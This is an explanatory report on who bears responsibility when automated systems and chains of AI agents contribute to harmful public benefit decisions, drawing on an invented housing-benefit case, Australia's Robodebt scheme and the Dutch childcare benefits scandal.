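# Assigning responsibility when a chain of AI agents produces a harmful public decision

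## What is a public decision made by a chain of AI agents?

In this report, a public decision is a choice a public body makes under a legal power that determines what a particular person may have or do, such as whether a tenant gets housing benefit, a patient gets care at home, or a foreign national may stay. The law gives each such power to a person or office, called the decision-maker. Writing as ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, Miller explains in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that only a legal person (a human being, or an entity such as a statutory corporation) can hold a statutory power, so nobody can delegate one to software. Miller adds that people who deal with the state, unlike a company's customers, usually cannot go to another provider.

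Software nonetheless does much of the work that leads up to these decisions. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make all or part of a decision that would otherwise need a person. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, applies the term to programs that follow hand-written rules, systems that learn patterns from data, and facial recognition.

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. An orchestrating agent splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. Usage is not settled. *Agentic AI* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority, points to around ten competing definitions in a single OECD report. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of government officials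 uses "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents. Vendors use the term more loosely, so a product sold as "agentic AI" may be a single document checker.

The most useful map of where agents sit among older tools comes from Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, published in June. They sort systems by what each kind allows officials, citizens and auditors to do:

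- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, as Florida's benefits eligibility platform does.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect the result. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect with a model of this kind.
- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants was one.
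- General-purpose systems start from a model that an outside company trained for broad use. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, belongs here.
- Agentic systems add the ability to act towards a goal over time. Estonia is rebuilding its Bürokratt chatbot in this direction, so that it can query government databases and eventually direct the agents of different agencies.

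A real chain will usually mix these. A mistake may come from a decades-old database even when the newest part of the chain is an agent.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A council pays a claimant housing benefit and uses an orchestrating agent to handle the claim. That agent assigns the residence check to one agent and the income check to another. The residence-checking agent finds the claimant's outward journey in a travel database, but the return journey is missing, so it reports that the claimant is abroad. The income-checking agent retrieves another person's earnings from a tax database and reports that the claimant earns too much. Under the council's settings, either warning is enough for a recommendation to stop payment. A drafting agent writes the letter. An official approves it in a batch of 200, the payments stop, and the claimant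 falls behind with the rent.

Both warnings are false, but either one was enough to withhold the benefit. A claimant who disproves one of them with a boarding pass for the return flight still doesn't receive the benefit.

### Four meanings of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the lost benefit may be asking about four separate things.

One is causation, meaning what contributed to the harm. The missing travel record, the mistaken tax match, the rule that either warning suffices, and the official's approval all contributed in some sense, so software and missing data can be causes as well as people's actions.

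Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It falls on people and organisations, and the council might owe money even if none of its staff acted badly.

Moral blame depends on what someone knew or should have known, and on what they could have done differently. An official who was told to clear 200 letters before lunch may deserve less blame than the manager who set the target. Philosophers dispute whether AI can create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

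Answerability is the duty to explain a decision and face its consequences, whether or not one caused the error. The head of the benefits office can owe the claimant an explanation even if they have never heard of the travel database.

In practice, one of the four can be settled without the others. MiDAS, a fraud-detection system run by Michigan's unemployment agency, treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct. By Ng's account, it falsely accused more than 40,000 residents between 2013 and 2015. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue state agencies for damages over breaches of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed in January 2023. The ruling and settlement dealt with liability but left open which official or contractor deserved the blame. The Australian government did not even admit liability when it settled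 a class action over Robodebt, its unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme.

### Ways to challenge or examine a decision

"Appeal" here covers both merits review and judicial review. In merits review, a tribunal or reviewing officer looks at the facts afresh and can substitute a new decision. In the invented case, the reviewer could accept the boarding pass and the claimant's payslips, and restore the benefit. In judicial review, a court considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. If the court finds it unlawful, it will typically set the decision aside and leave the council to decide again.

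An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and, in most countries, can recommend a remedy but not order one. The grounds for complaint can be broad. In New South Wales, according to Miller, they include mistakes of fact, failure to give required reasons, and conduct that complies with an unjust law. An audit examines a system or programme across many cases. It might reveal that the travel database loses thousands of return journeys, but it would not restore any one claimant's money.

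### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little to do with the act, and blaming everyone together, because that doesn't identify who was responsible.

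Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software, often from parts that other teams wrote, so a harmful fault may have no single author. Nissenbaum also described three other obstacles: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

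Both arguments still hold. In Britain the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2014 over shortfalls that came from faults in Horizon, its accounting software. Ng finds it hard to pinpoint the individuals responsible for Horizon, MiDAS and Robodebt. Some were hidden deep inside a large bureaucracy or behind ministers' orders to save money. Others were among the many IT staff who bought or built the systems, or the managers who authorised them.

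None of those scandals involved AI agents. A chain of agents still depends on all of those people, including whoever maintains the tax database and whoever chose the batch size, and it adds some difficulties of its own.

Agents can pass errors down the chain as facts. In the invented case, the travel database has a row for the outward journey but none for the return, and a careful clerk would write "no return on record". If the residence-checking agent instead writes "the claimant is abroad", the orchestrating agent receives that sentence without the rows behind it, and the drafting agent turns it into confident official prose. No later step restores the doubt lost at the first handover. Older software also passes errors along, usually as a code or a number. A language model produces an explanation as well, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations can seem authoritative while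 misstating the basis of an output. How often this would happen in actual casework is unknown, and Rystrøm and colleagues report that no current evaluation accurately captures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

A chain also includes handovers that no person sees. The official in the example gets a recommendation and a letter for each of 200 cases, and an hour spent on the batch allows 18 seconds per case. A person can read every answer from an ordinary chatbot before using it, but agents that act across several systems do so without review at each step. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move from the finished output to the running process, with staff monitoring the agents and intervening as they work.

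An agent's behaviour also varies between runs. Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, so an agent given the same file twice may search in a different order or word its finding differently. An investigator who reruns the claim might not see the error, but that would prove little about the run that stopped the payment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be harder to explain or reproduce.

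### How far public bodies use agents in such decisions

The closest match to the invented case is in Germany, where the digital ministry (BMDS) ran 20 pilots with nine start-ups in 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. According to OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), the pilots included housing eligibility checks in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf, housing benefit applications in Nettetal, care applications in Cologne and Berlin, and an orchestration layer in Borken.

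The ministry (BMDS) published its results in *Deutschland kann KI*. The report places the housing and care tools at a middle level of autonomy, meaning they plan and carry out intermediate steps by themselves within fixed limits. The Borken system is at the highest level, which covers software that reads from and writes to other systems unaided and works around faults it encounters. To comply with the law, no pilot allowed AI to decide a case fully autonomously or to issue an automated notice. Caseworkers made the final decisions, and the housing benefit pilot in Nettetal required a "four-eyes" check by humans.

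That limit is firm on paper, but the Borken system processed 1.3 million tokens (fragments of words) for each application, far more text than a caseworker could read before approving the result. A human can therefore make the final decision and still see very little of what led to it. The ministry also reports large savings, such as a 45% cut in processing time for care applications, though it was evaluating its own programme and wants to extend it. Members of the Bundestag have asked which projects only support staff and which involve steps directly relevant to a decision. That distinction is hard to make in the invented case, because a residence check is support work until its result stops a payment.

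British examples are more modest. Worcestershire County Council has a "Bus Pass AI Agent" that flags wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address. It helped process almost 2,500 applications in its first eight months and checked nearly 7,500 documents, with human oversight before the final decision, as Lepone (2026) reported in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*. The national benefits department uses automated decision-making in some areas and tells people how to ask for human review, according to a minister's answer of February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The answer covers automation in general, which may not involve agents. A separate plan in the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* would, as soon as 2027, give citizens agents that fill in forms for them, so these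 agents would work for the claimant rather than the decision-maker.

PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes a new system at the Kansas Department of Labor that handles "auto-adjudication" and leaves the cases that need judgement to staff. The article presents Kansas as part of a move to agents, but auto-adjudication can equally mean applying fixed rules. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI listed by US federal agencies in 2025, including 17 that supported service delivery and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration. These totals cover all kinds of AI, not only agents.

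Federal agencies must report extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those whose output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them on the ground that they were not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could easily make the same argument about every step in a chain, because the residence check, the income check and the draft letter each supply only part of the decision.

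In the documented cases, agents check housing claims, an orchestrating layer exists, and officials approve the results. Unlike the invented case, none of these deployments shows a chain of agents stopping someone's benefit with only a batch approval at the end. Human review is still under pressure. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

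### What research exists

Scholars have barely begun to study public decisions made by chains of AI agents. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agentic system. Nineteen studied black-box systems and 11 studied general-purpose ones. They could not tell what kind of system 50 of the papers (55%) were about, and 41% of the papers drew at least one conclusion broader than the evidence supported. Selecting highly cited papers may explain part of the gap, since recent papers have had less time to gather citations and agents of the current kind only began to emerge in 2023.

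The evidence on responsibility therefore comes mostly from simpler arrangements of databases, scoring tools and officials. Miller regards administrative law as "technology agnostic", meaning that its norms stay constant when the tools change, so a ruling on who may hold a power should apply whether the software is a spreadsheet or a team of agents. Findings about human oversight apply less well to agents. In one experiment, officials caught a bad risk score, which shows that they can check one number. But the official in the invented case faces 200 finished letters, each based on exchanges between agents that nobody read.

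## How did Robodebt produce unlawful debts, and who answered for them?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme had several official names, including the Online Compliance Intervention, but Australians know it as Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney is a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard some of the early challenges.

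Robodebt's software compared two records of a person's income and did some division, without using AI. The step that produced the false debts was easy to find, yet the government kept using it for four years.

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the welfare agency, and built the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare law and policy.

### From tax record to debt collector

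The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes this sequence:

1. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, and over what period. They could simply give the whole financial year as the period.
2. Software at Human Services compared the employer's figure with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink. For the three financial years from 2010-11, the department identified 866,857 possible overpayments in this way.
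3. The department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain the difference.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period. Often that meant all 26 fortnights of the year.
5. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn on full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department issued a debt notice, sometimes with a 10% penalty.
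6. The department took the money out of current benefits or demanded repayments. Private debt collectors pursued people who did not respond, and the government could seize their tax refunds.

Before Robodebt, the department already matched tax and welfare records. Staff picked out about 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department skipped that investigation and treated a discrepancy as enough for a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

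Most recipients could not easily do that. The department wrote to old addresses, and it deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. About 60% of the people in the 2015 pilots never responded. Some who did respond confirmed a correct annual total without being warned that the software would then average it. The software also failed to match some employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, a fault similar to the mistaken tax match in the invented housing case. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

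### The arithmetic of a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly declare no earnings while on benefits. The employer reports earnings of A$13,000 (13 × A$1,000) for the whole year.

The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and so counts A$500 of earnings for each fortnight the person was on benefit, or A$6,500 of false income in total. It also understates their pay by A$500 in each fortnight they worked, but this doesn't offset the first error because they received no benefit in those fortnights.

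The size of the debt depends on the income test. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The false A$500 creates an apparent overpayment of (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty raises the bill to A$2,860, although the person owes nothing.

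The annual total is correct (26 × A$500 is A$13,000), so checking it against the tax record would reveal no mistake. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the money over the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article on Austaxpolicy by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission.

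Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. To establish a debt, the department needed evidence that someone had earned too much in particular fortnights. An annual total cannot show this unless other evidence shows that the pay was steady, so averaging the total across fortnights was legitimate only in some cases. Before Robodebt, staff used averaging occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information.

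Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", used only after people had had a chance to correct the figures. But a person's silence is not evidence of what they earned, and recipients had no legal duty to disprove a debt that the department had not proved. The letters told people that they needed to respond, but did not invoke the department head's statutory powers to demand information. They asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

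Carney treats this reversal of the burden of proof as a legal fault separate from the lack of evidence. The penalty had an even weaker basis, because an average could hardly show that the recipient had broken a duty to report a change in income, which the department had to conclude before charging it.

None of these faults depended on automation. In 2015, while the online system was still being built, staff ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data when people did not answer. In early 2017 the Human Services minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging. The officers carrying out that step were still applying an unlawful method, and averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. The same could happen with a chain of AI agents. In the housing case, the official could read all 200 letters carefully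 and still approve bad decisions, because the council's settings let a single warning stop a payment.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the method

Recipients could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt on its merits. In 2016 and 2017 several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The tribunal stated this plainly in a decision of 8 March 2017. Human Services did not appeal that decision, and the manager of its appeals branch later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

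The department nonetheless applied each ruling only to the person who had won it. Staff obtained other evidence of that person's income, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's. Other recipients could not easily learn of these rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier, where the cases were heard. To bring a case, a person also had to suspect that the department had averaged their income, which was almost impossible to tell from its documents.

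The law did provide a way for individual rulings to influence general policy. The head of Social Services had to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and Human Services was supposed to refer rulings that raised significant legal questions. Human Services did not refer a ruling on averaging until mid-2018. Social Services then sought advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which concluded in an August draft that the method was not permissible. The department paid the bill, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

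About four in five of the scheme's reviews took place from 2017 onwards, after its unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Royal Commission's view, become apparent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards.

### What the court cases changed

Two recipients sought judicial review in the Federal Court. Ms Masterton filed in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated her debt within days. In March the government's lawyers advised that averaging could not establish that she owed anything. The department could have defended the method in court, but it reduced her debt to nil in the hope that this would end the case.

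Deanna Amato filed a similar challenge in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, also concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government settled *Amato*, and on 27 November the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

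*Amato* had an effect that the tribunal rulings did not, because it was a public declaration about reasoning that the department had used in a vast number of cases. The government had announced eight days earlier that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged data. Because the case settled, the court never heard a full defence of the method and had no occasion to ask who had designed the scheme or what they knew.

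A class action, *Prygodicz*, began on the day of that announcement. It claimed, among other things, that the government had unjustly enriched itself by keeping money it had no right to. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on this point. The government then promised to refund repaid debts and cancel the rest. About 381,000 people were due A$746 million in refunds, and Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion.

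The parties settled for a further A$112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration".

### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission had to work out who knew that the method was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a written brief that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was necessary, and promised that the way the department assessed income would not change. People removed the legal doubt in Robodebt, whereas in the invented housing case it is lost through a careless summary.

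The findings about ministers turned largely on what each had reason to ask:

- Scott Morrison, then Social Services minister and later prime minister, had signed the February brief. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had apparently changed.
- Marise Payne, the Human Services minister in 2015, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal.
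- Christian Porter, Social Services minister during the public outcry of early 2017, should have asked to see any legal advice his department held.
- Alan Tudge abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. He also failed to order a full review after learning that families had linked at least two suicides to the scheme.
- Michael Keenan, who took over Human Services in December 2017, received assurances that the scheme was legally sound, but there was by then enough reason for doubt that he should have checked.
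- Stuart Robert, minister when the scheme ended, publicly quoted figures on the accuracy of debts that he knew could not be right.

The ministers Payne and Keenan both relied on what officials told them. Ignorance, one of the two excuses that Thompson considered, was accepted for Payne but not for Keenan.

Among senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, drew the strongest criticism. The Royal Commission concluded that she knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that in 2017 she told staff to stop work on legal advice that her temporary replacement had requested. The department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, knew that the arguments for averaging were weak but never told executives so in writing. The Commission inferred that she kept quiet because they did not want to hear it. At Social Services, a lawyer who had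 helped write the 2014 warning was pressured by a colleague into producing advice in January 2017 that supported averaging as a last resort. The advice cited no legislation or case law for its central claim.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to help fix the scheme. The consultants had nearly finished a critical report when Campbell decided they should not deliver it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman came closest to stopping Robodebt. When the office began investigating in January 2017, officials at Social Services withheld the 2014 advice. They later handed it over, falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman had both pieces of advice before publishing a report in April 2017, but chose not to question the legality of averaging. Ministers used the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In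 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a passage on legality for a follow-up report, then removed it after Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, insisted that the legal position was "not uncertain". Officials deceived the Ombudsman, but the office also too readily accepted explanations that the Royal Commission found unconvincing.

### Consequences for individuals

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that hundreds of people complained, and that an inspector found the refusal flawed because the anti-corruption commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new investigation began in April 2025 without the commissioner's involvement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission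 published the results in *Operation Myrtleford* in March 2026.

| Person | Position at the time | Royal Commission's finding (2023) | Anti-corruption finding (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials preparing the Cabinet submission |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman |
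| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Failed to advise executives of the legal weakness | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

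Unlike the royal commission, the anti-corruption investigators had to decide whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption, so a person who was not found corrupt could still have done the job badly. Former prime minister Scott Morrison goes further in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), saying that the 2026 findings clear him of misleading Cabinet.

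None of the six referrals has led to a prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions its investigators obtained could not be used in a criminal trial. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) notes that both officials had already retired from the public service.

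A separate disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure the department sought legal advice, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Retirement and resignation limited what discipline could achieve. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

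The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also made two recommendations directly about automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, it called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People would have a clear route to review, departments would explain their systems online in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making for technical soundness and fairness. The government accepted all the numbered recommendations, at least in principle, and committed to developing such a legal framework.

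These measures would have exposed the averaging rule sooner, which is a strong argument for them. But they might not have ended it, since senior officials already had advice that the rule was unlawful.

### The Knox settlement

The largest compensation payment came from *Knox*, an appeal against the original class action settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Carney puts the overall cost of Robodebt's refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

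About 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Compensation can count as income and reduce a person's benefits, so some of them could have lost part of the money without a change in the law. In September 2026 the government announced legislation to prevent this. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, changes to social security, veterans' payments and disability support would come first, to avoid delaying payments due to start before the end of 2026. The government planned to legislate for the income tax exemption by the end of June 2027.

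## How was responsibility spread in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It made many of them repay everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother who had opened a letter demanding €125,000. Robodebt's false debts came from one formula, but in the Netherlands, parliament, two ministries, a risk model, fraud investigators and the highest administrative court all contributed to the debts.

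Much of what is known comes from *Ongekend onrecht* (*Unprecedented Injustice*, 2020), the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag. This committee of MPs questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, but junior officials were outside its remit.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority's benefits division paid the money in advance and calculated the final entitlement later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covered up to 96% of costs for a low-income family and a third for a rich one. The poorest parents therefore had the most to repay if the division later decided they were not entitled to the money.

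The Ministry of Social Affairs set the conditions for the benefit, while the Ministry of Finance, through the tax authority, paid and recovered it. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and also contains the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause. The clause would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits division to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without it.

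The law did not expressly say that a parent who broke one condition should lose a whole year's benefit. In 2009 the benefits division asked the government's lawyer about parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare bill. The lawyer advised judging each case individually and saw room for a proportionate reduction, but thought the strictest reading could be argued. The division chose that reading and later extended it to paperwork errors.

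Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parent should pay the remaining €1,200 but pays only €900. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay the full €10,800 because of a €300 shortfall. A proportionate calculation would allow a benefit of 90% of the €11,700 paid to the provider, or €10,530, so the parent would repay €270. In December 2019, the government switched to a calculation based on costs actually paid.

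### What the risk model did

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the Minister of Finance, gives the clearest description of the software. From 2013 the benefits division used a "risk classification model", a self-learning algorithm that estimated how likely an application was to contain an error. It learned from correct and incorrect past applications and used several dozen indicators, such as the number of children. Each month it scored all applications and sent the 100 highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check.

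Amnesty International adds that a parent's payments were suspended as soon as the application was selected, and that the official received no explanation of the score. The official therefore had to look for a problem without knowing why the application had seemed risky.

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. This was a poor guide to eligibility, because foreign nationals living in the country lawfully could also claim the benefit. The data protection authority found the indicator discriminatory and suggested a more precise test that would not have distinguished between Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners with a valid residence permit.

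Bouwmeester (2023) writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The regulator made a narrower finding, that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also held another. Officials did look up second nationalities, but in separate database searches for organised fraud. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they retrieved details of all 6,074 benefit applicants with that nationality.

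The model itself caused harm by selecting which parents officials checked and stopping those parents' payments during the check, but it did not determine how much they owed. If a Dutch parent and a foreign parent each had a €300 shortfall, both would owe €10,800 once an official found it, but the foreign parent could be more likely to be checked.

### How officials came to treat parents as fraudsters

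Officials also selected parents without the model. In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. In response, the government gave the benefits division €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing wrongful payments. A new fraud team, CAF, investigated childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud. The benefits division then stopped payments to an agency's customers as a group, before examining their cases individually.

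Senior officials discussed this as the "80/20" approach, assuming that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not. The 2020 committee found no data to support the ratio. In the CAF 11 case, investigators concluded that the childcare agency had not committed fraud, but officials still pursued the parents who used it. A parent could lose several years of benefit over one missing document.

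Officials could also label a debt as due to "intent or gross negligence". A common reason was that the parent had been late to report the end of childcare. Parents with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Other parents could ask for a repayment plan they could afford, and after two years the tax authority would largely stop collecting what was left.

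In February 2016 an internal memo proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by giving the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000. The committee could not find out what happened to the proposal, but Amnesty International says the threshold was used in practice.

From 2013 to 2020 the tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, the FSV, with entries on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners. Staff consulted it when they assessed benefit claims, built risk models and decided on fines, so one official's unproven suspicion could influence another official's decision years later. The intent label could similarly lead organisations outside the tax authority to refuse help with debts.

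### Why winning on the facts was not enough

Parents could appeal, but the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. A parent who convinced the judges that the childcare had taken place, that the mistake was honest and that only €300 was unpaid could still owe €10,800. The court held that it did not have to test the recovery against the principle of proportionality, which requires a decision's burden to be reasonable for its purpose. Bouwmeester reports that it consistently overruled lower courts that read the law less strictly.

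These rulings also made ministers less willing to change course. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, at first wanted parents in the Appelbloesem case to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full recovery on 19 December 2012, officials told Weekers that the law left no other option, and he gave in. The tax authority had itself chosen the strict reading of the law and gone to court to have it confirmed, then treated the confirmation as an obligation.

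Some challenges succeeded. The Council of State condemned the way officials had stopped payments in the CAF 11 case, but it left the recovery rule intact.

The court abandoned the rule in two judgments on 23 October 2019, holding that the tax authority had discretion over the amount to reclaim and had to avoid disproportionate consequences. Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime, which is strong evidence that the earlier severity was a choice. Two weeks before the judgments, the junior ministers at Finance and Social Affairs had decided to work out a proportionate calculation.

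In a 2021 review of its own role, the Council of State acknowledged that it had long failed to give parents the protection they could expect from the highest administrative court. It also admitted missing the wider failures at the tax authority. Its president said that the judges had focused too much on legal consistency, but added that lower courts had offered little resistance. This is only a partial defence, because the Council kept overturning the rulings of lower courts that did resist.

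The risk score was largely invisible in these disputes. Parents could not get meaningful information about the model, and the tax authority often refused even to say which documents were missing. The 2020 committee found that the government had sometimes withheld information to get the legal or political result it wanted, and that openness did not guide how officials compiled court files. A judge could easily have seen only an argument about receipts. In 2017 the same court had required disclosure of the assumptions in AERIUS, software used for nitrogen permits, but parents had never heard of the risk model, so they could hardly ask for similar disclosure.

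Disclosure alone would probably not have cancelled many debts before October 2019. It could have exposed discrimination in who was checked, but a parent with an unpaid contribution would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

### Was the algorithm the main cause?

Bouwmeester describes the fraud policy as "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters. This overstates the software's role, because the model estimated the risk of an error, while officials decided whether someone had acted with intent. Amnesty International, which focused its investigation on the model, more carefully calls it a small but important part of the scandal.

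Law and policy would probably have done most of the financial damage even without the model. The benefits division adopted the strict rule in 2009, four years before it introduced the model. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected at most 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. In roughly the same period, officials gave the intent label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. Only about 3,100 of the model's selections would have fallen in the months when it is known to have used the nationality indicator. These totals assume a constant monthly number, which would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

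The model could still have made the policy worse. It learned from past applications, so if officials had classed applications with trivial paperwork errors as incorrect, it would have learned to find more of them. And the discrimination seriously wronged even parents who ended up owing nothing.

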